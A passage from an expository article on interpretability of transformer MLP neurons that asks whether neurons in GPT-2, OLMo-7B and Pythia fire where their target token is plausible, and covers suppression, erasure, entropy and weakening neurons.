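Suppose a neuron fires only at missed cues, and we study positions where "again" is a serious candidate, with equal numbers of missed cues, false alarms and positions where the model was already right. "Again" follows 40% of the time when the neuron fires and 22.5% of the time when it doesn't, so the neuron fires where "again" is plausible if we judge by the actual continuation. But it fires where "again" is implausible if we judge by the model's probability before the neuron acts, which is 5% when the neuron fires and 40% when it doesn't.

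The result also depends on which positions the experiment compares. Most positions in a real text are unrelated to "again", and its probability there is 0.01% before the neuron acts, compared with 5% at a missed cue. An experiment on all positions could therefore find that the neuron fires where "again" is plausible by both measures, while an experiment limited to positions where "again" is a serious candidate would find that the measures disagree.

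The formula also helps explain why training can leave harmful connections in place, such as the one from "IN" to "utions". When the rest of the model already gives a token almost no probability, wrongly raising its score by 1 barely increases the loss, as in the last row, so training does little to correct the mistake.

A more general result covers activations of either sign. Suppose that training has found the best strength for a neuron's effect on its target token, given everything else in the model, and that this strength is positive. If a is the neuron's activation and p is again the probability without the neuron, then over the training text

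average of a · (q − p) > 0

This holds because the loss is a convex function of the strength if we treat the scale of the final normalization as fixed. For the loss to be lowest at a positive strength, it must start falling as the strength increases from zero, and the rate at which it starts falling is exactly this average. Positive activations should therefore tend to occur where the model under-predicts the token, and negative ones where it over-predicts it. The result constrains only the average, not each position. It also assumes that the model can adjust the effect on one token separately, which the tiny transformer couldn't do for "utions".

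A neuron has access only to the residual stream, not to q. It can respond to evidence there that hasn't yet had its full effect on the score, such as a word earlier in the sentence that makes "again" likely. It might also correct a regular bias. If the earlier layers consistently score "again" too low whenever they favour it, a neuron that reads the "again" direction and adds more of it will lower the loss. A neuron that reads and writes the same token can therefore be useful, but only where the existing score is too low.

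### Do neurons fire just before the token they promote?

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) made one of the first large comparisons between neurons' output weights and the text that makes them fire. It studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 ungated ReLU neurons in each layer. For every neuron, it found the training text that gave the highest activation and checked whether the token that came next was the one the neuron's output weight promotes most.

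There were almost no matches in layers 1 to 10, but the match rate rose quickly from layer 11, reaching 3.5%. A random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would be right 0.0004% of the time, so 3.5% is thousands of times higher than chance. This baseline makes the evidence for the hypothesis look stronger than it is, though, because tokens such as "the" appear far more often than a random token. If many neurons favour common tokens, some of their matches will be coincidences. A better baseline would pair each neuron's output weights with the top text of another neuron in the same layer.

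The match rate of 3.5% is only weak evidence against the plausibility hypothesis, because the test is very demanding. It uses one text per neuron and accepts one token, and many neurons have no clear target token. Geva and colleagues therefore also selected the 100 output weights that most strongly favoured a single token, 97 of them from layers 11 to 16, and checked the 50 top texts for each. In 46 cases, at least one text continued with the neuron's top token. The share of texts that did so varied widely between neurons. It was 92% for a "part" neuron, with texts such as "owing in large part", 68% for an "each" neuron and 4% for a "jail" neuron.

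A neuron can respond to a recognizable pattern even when its top output token isn't the next word, so the low rates don't mean that the neurons fired at random. The researchers asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 texts that most activated each of 160 neurons, and the students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers the texts often shared their last word, and in the upper layers they more often shared a topic. The poor match in the lower layers may also come from applying the unembedding too early in the model.

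A neuron's top token also rarely determines the prediction by itself. In at least 68% of the examples, the token most favoured by a layer's combined output was not the top token of any of its neurons. When a layer changed the leading prediction, the new one was usually not the token that the layer favoured most. Geva and colleagues suggested that the layer may instead be suppressing the old prediction.

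#### The "an" neuron of GPT-2 Large

A more detailed case came in 2023 from the discovery of a single neuron. Researchers at a 48-hour hackathon wanted to know how GPT-2 predicts "an" rather than "a" before the next word appears. They found a text about picking fruit, ending in "picked", for which GPT-2 Large gave "an" a probability of 64%. When they changed "apple" to "lemon" in the text, the model gave "a" a higher probability than "an".

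They then ran the lemon text again, but replaced the activation of one neuron with its value from the apple text. This form of ablation measures how much of the difference between the two runs depends on that neuron. Replacing the activation of neuron 31.892 restored 50% of the original difference between the scores of "an" and "a". Replacing the activations of all the neurons in its layer together restored 49%, so the others contributed nothing overall. The result applies to one carefully chosen text.

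In ordinary text, the next token was "an" in all 20 examples where the neuron's activation was highest. Over about 10 million tokens of varied text, the model also ranked "an" first more often as the neuron's activation rose, and always did so at the highest activations. The second finding partly reflects the neuron's own effect on the scores, since its output weight points strongly toward "an". The first finding doesn't have this problem because it uses the actual next token.

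The model ranked "an" first only about 1,500 times, although "an" occurred 12,000 times. A model with accurate probabilities could produce the same gap, because if it gave "a" 60% and "an" 30% at thousands of positions, it would never rank "an" first at any of them. Showing that the model under-predicts "an", which would make the neuron useful, would require comparing its probabilities with actual frequencies.

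In the fruit example, the logit lens suggests that the layers before the neuron's missed a cue for "an". Over those layers, the scores moved toward "a" and away from "an". The neuron's discoverers think this happened because the early layers mostly work out that an article is needed, and "a" is the more common article. At layer 31, the score of "an" jumped relative to "a". Just before the neuron acted, "an" was probably plausible compared with most of the vocabulary, but its score was too low compared with that of "a".

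Most of this analysis concerned the output weight. A commenter pointed out that the size of an output weight is somewhat arbitrary, because a model can double w_out and halve w_in to much the same effect. (In a gated neuron the effect is exactly the same.) The discoverers agreed that they hadn't properly examined how the rest of the network drives the neuron through its input weight. They had looked briefly and found that the input weight also points toward "an", though less strongly than the output weight. They thought the neuron might partly boost a signal that is already there. That fits the plausibility hypothesis, but the support comes from the input weight rather than the output weight.

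### Two OLMo neurons that read what they write

OLMo-7B has gated neurons for which all three weight vectors agree. Gerstner and Schütze describe one for "review" and one for "well", both in layer 28:

| | Neuron 28.4737 | Neuron 28.9766 |
|---|---|---|
| Target token | "review" | "well" |
| Cosine of w_gate and w_in | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Cosine of w_gate and w_out | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Cosine of w_in and w_out | 0.71 | 0.60 |
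| Largest positive activation | 13.75, on the line break after an e-book's description | 18.63, on "Oh" |
| What follows there | "Reviews" | ", well" |
| Largest negative activation | −2.25, on "this" in "at the bottom of this" | −3.66, on "more" in "understand them more" |
| What follows there | "post" | "fully" |

The "review" neuron is the reinforcing neuron mentioned earlier, which boosts a token that the residual stream already promotes. Its other top examples are also contexts where "review" would ordinarily appear.

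The "well" neuron works in the same way, but the tokens its gate weight counts against most are "far" and "high", which can fill some of the same places in a sentence, as in "as far" and "as high". The gate may therefore help to separate "well" from these alternatives, and not just detect that "well" is a candidate. In the neuron's strongest example, the text after "Oh" is a comma and then "well". This is a miss if plausibility is measured by the actual next token, but a reader would accept "Oh well" without the comma, so the result depends heavily on the measure used.

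These examples are good evidence that some gated neurons fire strongly where their target token is plausible, both to a reader and by the prior score. The agreement with the prior score is only partly built into the weights. The "review" neuron's input and output weights have a cosine of 0.71, so about half of the input weight's squared length lies along the output weight, and the other half responds to something else.

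The two neurons are also not typical. Gerstner and Schütze chose them because their output weights singled out a few tokens more sharply than those of the other prediction and suppression neurons of their type. Only 83 of the 1,319 prediction neurons in OLMo-7B have a cosine between w_in and w_out above 0.5. Another 274 have a cosine below −0.5, which makes them weakening neurons, and the remaining 962 fall in between. If most prediction neurons fire where their target token is already favoured, they can't do so simply by having an input weight that matches their output weight.

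### What the output weight leaves open

For a neuron in the last layer, the output weight determines the effect of an activation almost completely. If a is the activation and r is the number by which the final normalization divides, the neuron's contribution to the score of token t is

a · (w_out · u_t) / r

The activation a determines when the neuron fires, and the formula for a doesn't include w_out. Two neurons could have the same output weight along "again", but both reading weights of the first could lie along "again" and both reading weights of the second along minus-"again". Every method based on output weights would treat these neurons as identical, because their output weights have the same cosine with each token in the vocabulary. But the first neuron is most active when the residual stream favours "again", and the second when the stream counts against it.

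Training doesn't remove this ambiguity, because either neuron could lower the loss. The first would help if the earlier layers raised the probability of "again" too little, and the second if they suppressed it too often. We would have to examine the rest of the model to find out which error the earlier layers make.

In a gated neuron, the output weight alone doesn't determine whether the neuron raises or lowers a token's score, because the activation can be strongly negative, as Gerstner and Schütze stress. For example, the activation of the "review" neuron is −2.25 on "this" in "at the bottom of this". The neuron therefore lowered the score of "review" there, even though "review" would have been a plausible next word.

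## Neurons that fire for a plausible token and lower its score

Some neurons are most active where a certain group of tokens is likely to come next, but their output lowers the scores of those tokens. Because of this restraining case, knowing when a neuron fires is not enough to tell whether it raises or lowers a token's score.

### Suppression neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* identifies suppression neurons by the high kurtosis and negative skew of the cosines between their output weights and the token unembeddings. These neurons suddenly become much more common in the last layers. One suppression neuron in GPT-2 medium lowers the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which the year neuron described earlier raises. Another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.

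The paper compares each neuron's activations at positions where the next token belongs to the neuron's set with its activations elsewhere. The suppression neurons activated far more often when the next token belonged to the set, for example when a year such as "1970" came next. So if plausibility is judged by the token that actually comes next, these neurons fire where their target tokens are plausible. The neuron's own effect on the scores can't have produced this result, because the text is fixed in advance.

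The paper suggests that a suppression neuron fires when a token from its set is plausible but not certain. The paper doesn't test this intuition, but it fits the observation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that years make up 0.5% of all tokens, and that a neuron fires at 60% of the positions just before a year and at 1% of all other positions. The neuron is 60 times as likely to fire before a year as elsewhere, but other positions are so much more common that a year follows only 23% of the time when it fires. If the rest of the model gave years a probability of 40% at the positions where the neuron fires, lowering their scores would reduce the loss.

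To test this, one could remove the neuron's contribution and compare the probability the model then assigns to a year with how often a year follows. If that probability were too high where the neuron fires, the neuron would be correcting an error.

GPT-2 medium also has several prediction neurons and several suppression neurons for the same set of tokens, such as years. *Universal Neurons* suggests that they work as an ensemble: the neurons' errors are partly independent, so their sum gives a better estimate of whether a year comes next. If so, the effect of one suppression neuron is weak evidence of whether the model as a whole favours a year at that position.

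These neurons have no gate, so a strong activation always lowers the target tokens, which isn't true of gated neurons.

### Late layers that push down the leading token

Researchers had already seen a similar effect in whole layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They calculated how much each layer's output raised or lowered the score of the token that the model finally ranked first, and found that late MLP layers often lowered it.

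They then took an attention layer that promoted this token and replaced its output with its output on other prompts. Later MLP layers lowered the token's score less after the replacement, so their effect depended at least partly on the attention layer's promotion of the token. Some later attention layers also promoted the token more. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the lost score. After a replacement at layer 23, almost all of the compensation came from the MLP layers.

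This behaviour is called erasure. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate it with an early component that raises a score and a later one that cancels 70% of the rise. If the early component adds 1, the later one subtracts 0.7. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. This counts as erasure only if the later component is responding to the early one, and not if a third component caused both the rise and the fall.

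Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. An attention layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to carry information between positions. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the output of one head just before the last MLP layer with its output on unrelated text. They then selected the positions where the MLP layer compensated most and, at each position, the neuron that compensated most. In most cases this neuron had been lowering the score of the correct next token, and it lowered the score less after the replacement. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's score at these positions, so a layer can raise a token's score while some of its neurons lower it.

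The same kind of compensation occurs in LLaMA-7B, whose neurons are gated. The cases studied were the positions where one late head promoted the correct token most strongly. In more than 40% of them, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of the head's effect.

The experiment shows that erasing neurons exist but not how common they are, because choosing the neuron whose effect rises most out of thousands favours neurons that started low. The erasing neurons varied from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest at more than 16% of the selected positions. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons erase different tokens and may be the suppression neurons described above. That would fit, because a neuron that lowers the scores of years can help erase a token only if it is a year.

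Some erasure does not concern the final prediction. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers. In five of seven model families, including OLMo, it averaged about −0.2, which means each layer partly reversed the one before it. The cosine would be around zero or positive if each layer only added new information or reinforced old information. The reversal was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and both attention and MLPs contributed to it. In OLMo-7B, the effect was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%.

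GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, although it has many late suppression neurons, so the two effects are probably different. In OLMo, then, a neuron in an early or middle layer that writes against what it reads may be reversing part of the previous layer's output, and the token closest to its output weight may have little to do with the neuron's function.

### Neurons that work against the correct verb

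*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct causal evidence. It examines how Pythia-1b, a model with 16 layers of ungated neurons, chooses between singular and plural verbs in sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are". Yao and colleagues found that a small group of components largely determines this choice. Ten neurons at the subject respond to plural nouns, and one attention head in layer 13 carries the subject's grammatical number to the position before the verb. At that position, eight neurons in the last two layers adjust the scores of the verb forms.

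Three of these eight neurons promote the correct form. The other five, which the study calls anti-agreement neurons, lower it:

| Neuron | Verb forms it lowers | Mean activation, singular subject | Mean activation, plural subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.6221 | plural | −0.05 | 0.69 |
| 15.2511 | plural | −0.05 | 1.36 |
| 15.3382 | plural | −0.08 | 1.22 |
| 15.6710 | plural | −0.07 | 0.77 |
| 15.2305 | singular | 1.46 | −0.10 |

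The first four neurons are active when the subject is plural, which is when "are" or "have" is grammatical, and they lower the scores of those forms. The fifth does the same for singular verbs.

Yao and colleagues measured the effect using the agreement gap, the log probability of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. The gap averaged 3.48 over 192 test sentences, so the correct form was typically about 32 times as likely as the incorrect one. Replacing one anti-agreement neuron's activation with its average widened the gap by 2.7% to 7.0%, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by 1.10 to 1.28. Replacing all five neurons' activations widened the gap by 24.7%, which raises the ratio to about 77.

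These figures overstate how much the neurons lower the correct verb's score when they are active. The replacement value is an average over singular and plural subjects, roughly 0.65 for neuron 15.2511. In a plural sentence, the replacement halves the neuron's activation, which raises the score of the correct plural verb. In a singular sentence, it turns on a neuron that is normally silent, which lowers the score of the incorrect plural verb and so also widens the gap between the correct and incorrect verbs. For a neuron in the last layer, about half of the measured effect should come from sentences in which the neuron normally does almost nothing. Setting the activation to zero would avoid this problem without changing the direction of the result, because the neuron's output favours the wrong verb form when it is active.

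A neuron that narrows the gap could still improve the model's predictions. After "The keys to the cabinet", the text could continue with "in", "that" or many other words. If the model gave "are" too much probability overall, a neuron that lowered it could reduce the loss. The study didn't measure the effect on loss. Yao and colleagues also deliberately kept strong anti-agreement neurons in the circuit, so five out of eight isn't an estimate of how common such neurons are.

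### Neurons that lower the current token

Some neurons look like suppression neurons but respond to the token that has just appeared. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found them in Meta's OPT models, which have ungated ReLU neurons. They called a neuron a token detector if at least 95% of its activations came from a set of at most five tokens, and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those was the current token. The tokens were usually variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". The largest model, with 66 billion parameters, had 5,351 token detectors in the first half of its layers.

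A token detector's output weight usually raises the scores of likely next words and lowers the score of the word that triggered it. For example, the "weather" neuron raises "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers "weather", and a "school" neuron raises "district" and lowers "school". More than 80% of the token detectors had output weights that pointed away from the tokens that triggered them.

The "weather" neuron fires on the word "weather", when a second "weather" is very unlikely to come next, so plausibility doesn't explain why it fires. But an experiment that measured plausibility by the prior score could easily count "weather" as plausible. Belrose and colleagues found that in OPT-125M, the logit lens often ranks the current token first in more than half of the layers. At such a layer, "weather" would have a high prior score just when the neuron fires, and the neuron would seem to lower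 the score of a plausible token.

A better test would use text such as "The forecast promised better", where "weather" is likely to come next but isn't the current token. A suppression neuron for "weather" should often fire there, but a token detector should not.

### Neurons that lower whichever token leads

Entropy neurons also lower the probability of plausible tokens, but they don't target any particular token. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. Katz and Belinkov observed these neurons in GPT-2, and *Universal Neurons* later found them independently and named them. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues then worked out how they act in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

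The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero. Entropy neurons write nearly all of their output into these dimensions. This barely changes any score directly, but it increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalization divides by a larger number and all the scores move closer together.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give them probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. If an entropy neuron doubles the number that the normalization divides by, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The leading token has lost probability, as it would if a suppression neuron had acted on it. But the order is the same, and the neuron would have lowered the probability of any other token that was in the lead. Other entropy neurons instead shorten the vector, which sharpens the distribution.

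To tell entropy neurons apart from others, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average twice, once letting the normalization adjust and once holding its divisor fixed. Fixing the divisor removed much of the effect on the loss for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. A suppression neuron should keep most of its effect when the divisor is fixed, because it acts on the scores directly. They found entropy neurons in models from several families, including LLaMA-2 7B and Gemma 2B, which have gated neurons.

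One proposal is that entropy neurons keep a model from copying its context too readily. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts that state a falsehood and then begin to repeat it, such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". They sorted the answers by whether each matched the false statement, the model's own knowledge or neither, and then replaced each entropy neuron's activation with its average.

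In Phi-1.5, 2.5% of the answers that had matched neither the false statement nor the model's own knowledge switched to copying the false statement after the replacement, compared with 0.3% after the same replacement in random sets of neurons. Among answers that had matched the model's own knowledge, only 0.4% switched to copying, compared with 0.2% for the random sets. For Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, the overall effect was harder to distinguish from that of random neurons.

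The changes are small, and rescaling alone doesn't easily explain them. The models always chose the top token, which stays the same if all scores shrink by the same factor. The changes in the chosen token must come from something else, such as a part of the output weights that affects particular tokens, or constant terms that some models add to the scores. The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that flattening the distribution limits copying.

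### Why lower a plausible token?

The three common suggestions are that this kind of neuron corrects over-confidence, hedges against a confident mistake, or clears information that the model has already used.

The loss formula showed that lowering a token's score helps only where the model over-predicts that token, so the first two suggestions are closely related. Suppose there are two possible next tokens, and the model gives one of them a probability of 99.9% in contexts where that token is correct 98% of the time. The average loss is 0.139. Lowering the probability to 98% raises the loss slightly at the 98% of positions where that token is correct but lowers it much more at the others, so the average falls to 0.098.

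The best evidence for hedging comes from an entropy neuron in GPT-2 small, 11.2378. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average and compared the loss at individual positions. Without the cap, the neuron slightly increased the loss where the model was right and prevented a much larger loss where the model was confidently wrong. In one text about skin peeling, the model strongly expected "Mes" to continue as "Mesotherapy", but it didn't. The neuron was active there and reduced the loss.

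The same neuron responds to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues built texts from 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, which GPT-2 small learns to predict with high confidence. Limiting the neuron's activation during the copy reduced the entropy by up to 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the activation close to its level in the first half of the text, so the neuron was responding to the information that made the next token predictable. In these artificial texts the copied token is always correct, so flattening the distribution can only increase the loss. Flattening it could help in ordinary text, where a repeated passage can end at any point.

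There is no evidence this good for neurons with a target token. No one has shown that GPT-2 medium over-predicts years where its year-suppressing neurons fire, or that Pythia-1b over-predicts the verbs whose scores its anti-agreement neurons lower. McGrath and colleagues also left open whether erasure in late MLP layers improves the probabilities. The closest case is neuron 23.417 of Pythia-410M, which lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues found that this brings the model's output closer to the overall token frequencies in its training data, and inferred that the model tends to over-predict common tokens. But this neuron acts on the whole vocabulary according to how common each token is, rather than on a small set of tokens.

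Clearing better explains the token detectors. A model must gradually turn information about the current token into a prediction of the next one, and Voita and colleagues argue that these neurons explicitly remove the old information. They inferred this from activations and output weights, without removing any neurons. The neurons could also lower the score of "weather" after "weather" simply because that score is too high while the current token is still present in the residual stream. To tell the two explanations apart, one could restore the removed information and see whether later layers work less well, apart from any direct effect the restored information has on the score of "weather".

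Clearing can't explain why a neuron in the last layer lowers a plausible token's score, because no later layer could use the freed space. Such a neuron must either improve the final probabilities or make them worse in a way that training hasn't removed.

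## Gate and input weights and the case for implausibility

The case for implausibility starts from the gate and input weights, because they alone determine when a neuron fires. In some neurons whose w_out points along a token's direction, both of these weights point in the opposite direction. When the residual stream contains evidence against the token, both weights have a positive dot product with it, so the neuron fires and adds the token's direction back.

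The "again" neuron has this pattern, and a neuron for "these" has a weaker version of it. The argument assumes that the reading weights respond mainly to the token and that the gate is open when the neuron has its effect, but either assumption could be wrong.

### Reading weights that lie only partly along a token

Neuron 29.10900 of OLMo-7B, whose target token is "these", has a cosine of −0.58 between w_in and w_out. If we scale both vectors to length one, then

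w_in = −0.58 w_out + 0.82 r

where r is some direction perpendicular to w_out. Only a third of the squared length of w_in lies against the output weight. Suppose the residual stream has a component of 1 along w_out, so that it favours "these", and a component of 2 along r. The input reading is −0.58 + 1.64 = 1.06. It is positive even though the stream favours the token.

If the residual stream varied equally in all directions, the input reading and the component along w_out would have a correlation of −0.58 over a large text. Real residual streams vary much more in some directions than in others, as *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) stresses. If r lies near a direction of large variation, the rest of the input weight will mostly determine the reading, and the token will have little effect on it.

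The output weight isn't exactly the token's direction either. Suppose w_out has a cosine of 0.6 with the unembedding direction of "these". Given the cosine between w_in and w_out, w_in could then have any cosine between −1.00 and +0.31 with that direction. The most likely value is about −0.35, which assumes that the parts of w_in and the unembedding direction that don't lie along w_out are perpendicular to each other. A negative cosine between w_in and w_out is therefore only indirect evidence that w_in points away from the neuron's target token, so we have to compare w_in with the unembedding itself. Gerstner and Schütze did this by listing the top and bottom tokens of each weight vector.

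A neuron's trigger is also harder to infer from its weights than its effect. Avrahamy and colleagues, who split weight vectors into separate concepts, note that different inputs activate different components of a reading weight, while all the components of an output weight contribute whenever the neuron fires. For example, if w_out contains the direction of "these", every positive activation adds some of that direction, but a neuron whose w_in contains minus-"these" may fire for reasons unrelated to that component.

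### Double checking

Most gated neurons have nearly perpendicular reading weights. One might expect such a neuron to test two unrelated things, but Gerstner and Schütze found cases in which both weights seem to represent the same concept. They call this double checking. It is possible because two perpendicular vectors can both be fairly similar to a third:

w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1), u = (1, 1)

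The two reading weights have a cosine of 0 with each other, but each has a cosine of 1/√2, about 0.71, with u. For the implausibility argument, u would be the minus-token direction.

Using two different reading weights makes the neuron more precise. If both reading weights were (1, 0), both readings would be positive whenever the first entry of x was positive, which is true on half the plane. With (1, 0) and (0, 1), both entries must be positive, which is true on only a quarter of it. In general, if the angle between the reading weights is θ degrees, both readings are positive for a share (180 − θ)/360 of all directions. The reading weights of the "these" neuron have a cosine of 0.50, so the angle between them is 60 degrees and both readings are positive for a third of all directions.

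The same geometry limits how much of each weight can lie along the token's direction. If the gate and input weights are perpendicular, the squares of their cosines with that direction add up to at most 1. When the two cosines are equal, neither can exceed 0.71, so at least half of each weight's squared length must lie in other directions.

A failed check also doesn't leave the neuron silent. If we ignore the curve of Swish and just multiply the two readings in the example, the activation is

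x₁ · x₂ = ¼ (x₁ + x₂)² − ¼ (x₁ − x₂)²

The first term grows with the component of x along u, and the second with its component along the perpendicular direction (1, −1). When the second term is larger, the gate and input readings have opposite signs. If the gate reading is positive, the neuron subtracts a possibly large multiple of w_out.

Neuron 25.8607 of OLMo-7B may work this way. Its gate and input weights both favour city-related tokens, though the two vectors aren't very similar, and its output weight favours city-related tokens over places such as villages and national governments. It activates on "Paris". Gerstner and Schütze infer from the weights that when the gate opens but the input reading doesn't indicate a city, the neuron instead promotes related interpretations, such as "Paris" meaning the French government. They call this a quick analysis based mostly on the weights, so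 I would treat it as an illustration of what the geometry permits.

### The neurons for "these", "when" and "there"

Gerstner and Schütze's case studies include three neurons whose reading weights don't match their output weight. The table gives the first two in the orientation used throughout. The orientation rule is arbitrary for the third, so the table gives its stored signs, which are easier to follow.

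| | Neuron 29.10900 | Neuron 30.10972 | Neuron 29.4180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target token | "these" | "when" | "there" |
| Cosine of w_gate and w_in | 0.50 | 0.45 | −0.03 |
| Cosine of w_gate and w_out | −0.50 | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Cosine of w_in and w_out | −0.58 | −0.42 | 0.07 |
| w_gate favours | "today", "nowadays" | minus-"when" | "here", "therein" |
| w_gate counts against | "these" | "when" | "there", "we" |
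| w_in favours | minus-"these" | "timing", "dates" | "here", "in" |
| Largest positive activation | 12.79 | 6.14 | 14.41 |
| Largest negative activation | −2.18 | −2.67 | −2.31 |

The "these" neuron comes closest to the implausibility argument. Gerstner and Schütze interpret its reading weights as two separate checks, one that "these" is absent from the residual stream and one that a prediction such as "today" or "nowadays" is present. The neuron activates most strongly on "hat", in a sentence about how social media tools "come and go at the drop of a hat". The next token in the text is a full stop, so "these" is implausible if judged by the actual continuation. But a reader would find "these" plausible, because the sentence describes the present and could well continue with "these days".

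This looks like a missed cue. "Today", "nowadays" and "these days" can all fill the same place in a sentence, so a stream that strongly favours "today" but counts against "these" has probably given "these" too low a score. The evidence for "today" would then make the neuron fire and raise the score for "these", while the minus-"these" part of the weights would keep it from adding more when that score is already high. Both hypotheses would be right, since the token would be implausible by its prior score but plausible to a reader. However, the case study doesn't show how much each part contributes to the readings, and the "today" part alone could also explain a large activation.

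The "when" neuron opens its gate when the residual stream points away from "when". If the stream also points toward words about time, such as "dates", the input reading is positive and the neuron makes "when" more likely. The input reading is negative if the stream points away from those words, and the neuron then makes "when" even less likely. The neuron's effect on "when" therefore depends on its input weight as well as its gate weight.

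Many of the neuron's strongest activations are on "at", in contexts that call for "at once". The model may have learned "at when" from a bad paraphrase, as described earlier. If it didn't, the neuron is promoting a word that doesn't belong there. The largest activation of the opposite sign comes after "Take pleasure in the rest of the new year", where the next sentence begins with "You". This is compatible with the interpretation that words about time are absent, even though the text is about a date, because the logit lens describes which tokens the stream favours next, and a word such as "dates" is unlikely at the end of a sentence whatever the topic.

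Gerstner and Schütze interpret both reading weights of the "there" neuron as checks for whether a complement of place, such as "here" or "therein", is expected. The neuron activates most strongly on "or" in "here or", where the next token is "there", so it fires on a plausible token, judged by either the actual continuation or a reader. The gate weight does point partly away from "there", with a cosine of −0.41 to the output weight. But that component accounts for only 16 percent of the gate weight's squared length, and the cosine between w_in and w_out is close to zero, so the neuron seems to respond mostly to an expected kind of word and promote one member of that kind. Someone who looked only at the gate's bottom tokens would group it with the neurons that fire on implausibility. Its largest negative activation is on "there" in "paid there", where it lowers the score of a second "there".

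### How often reading and writing conflict

To find out whether such neurons are common, Gerstner and Schütze sorted every neuron by the cosine between w_in and w_out and the absolute value of the cosine between w_gate and w_out. They counted a cosine as clearly different from zero if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which gives six classes.

Their running example uses "review" as the token and "the next word is a verb" as an unrelated condition. In a strengthening neuron, all three weights lie along "review", and the neuron adds more "review" when it is already present. In a conditional strengthening neuron, the gate weight tests whether a verb is expected. If one is, the neuron adds "review" when the stream contains "review" and minus-"review" when the stream contains minus-"review". Weakening and conditional weakening neurons do the reverse. In a proportional change neuron, the gate and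 output weights lie along "review", and the input weight tests whether a verb is expected. When "review" is present, the neuron raises it if a verb is expected and lowers it if not. In an orthogonal output neuron, the output weight resembles neither the gate weight nor the input weight.

The counts for OLMo-7B follow from their table if we merge each class with its "atypical" variant, in which the two reading weights don't have the cosine one would expect from the other two cosines:

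| Class | Cosine of w_in and w_out | Size of cosine of w_gate and w_out | All neurons | Prediction neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 260 | 21 |
| Conditional strengthening | above 0.5 | up to 0.5 | 122,347 | 62 |
| Weakening | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 847 | 187 |
| Conditional weakening | below −0.5 | up to 0.5 | 12,483 | 87 |
| Proportional change | between −0.5 and 0.5 | above 0.5 | 23,942 | 136 |
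| Orthogonal output | between −0.5 and 0.5 | up to 0.5 | 192,377 | 826 |
| Total | | | 352,256 | 1,319 |

Of the prediction neurons, 21% (274) are weakening and 6% (83) are strengthening, compared with 4% and 35% of all neurons. Neurons that clearly promote a few tokens are therefore much more likely than others to be weakening. This may have little to do with promoting tokens, because prediction neurons and weakening neurons are both concentrated in the last layers. Comparing neurons within each layer would show whether their position explains the difference.

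In our orientation, "prediction neuron" and "suppression neuron" describe only whether w_out points toward or away from a few tokens. A prediction neuron whose activation is usually negative therefore usually lowers the logits of those tokens.

Of the 410 suppression neurons, only one is of a weakening type and none is of a strengthening type. When w_in and w_out are clearly opposed in a neuron with a few clear target tokens, w_out almost always points toward the tokens and w_in away from them, as the implausibility argument requires. OLMo-7B has 274 neurons of this kind and one of the opposite kind, with w_in pointing toward the tokens and w_out away from them.

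The gate weight narrows the number down. In the 187 unconditional weakening neurons, the gate weight is also aligned with the output direction, usually with a negative cosine. These neurons can fire strongly when the stream counts against the token. In the other 87, the gate depends mostly on something else, so the stream may favour the token or count against it when the gate is open. But neurons in different groups can have almost the same gate cosine. The "these" neuron counts as conditional with a gate cosine of −0.4992, but would be unconditional at −0.5001.

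The threshold also misses milder conflicts. The "when" neuron's value of −0.42 is about 27 standard deviations from the mean for random directions, but the neuron counts as neither weakening nor strengthening. Gerstner and Schütze describe 0.5 as a fairly permissive cutoff, chosen to make the classes informative. They found no cluster of neurons at zero in their plots, and many neurons in the orthogonal output class belong to clusters centred on small positive or negative values.

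The cosine between one neuron's input weight and another neuron's output weight is a better baseline than random vectors. If all the input weights in a layer shared some direction and all the output weights shared the opposite one, every neuron would seem to weaken what it reads, even if input and output weights were paired at random. Gerstner, AlQuabeh, Inui and Schütze use such mismatched pairs as the baseline in *Weakening Neurons* (2026), which Oh and colleagues describe as the successor to the six-class study. The paper sorts neurons into strengthening and weakening by the same cosine between w_in and w_out, and the phrase "outsize influence" in its full title refers to the weakening ones.

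### From strengthening to weakening through the layers

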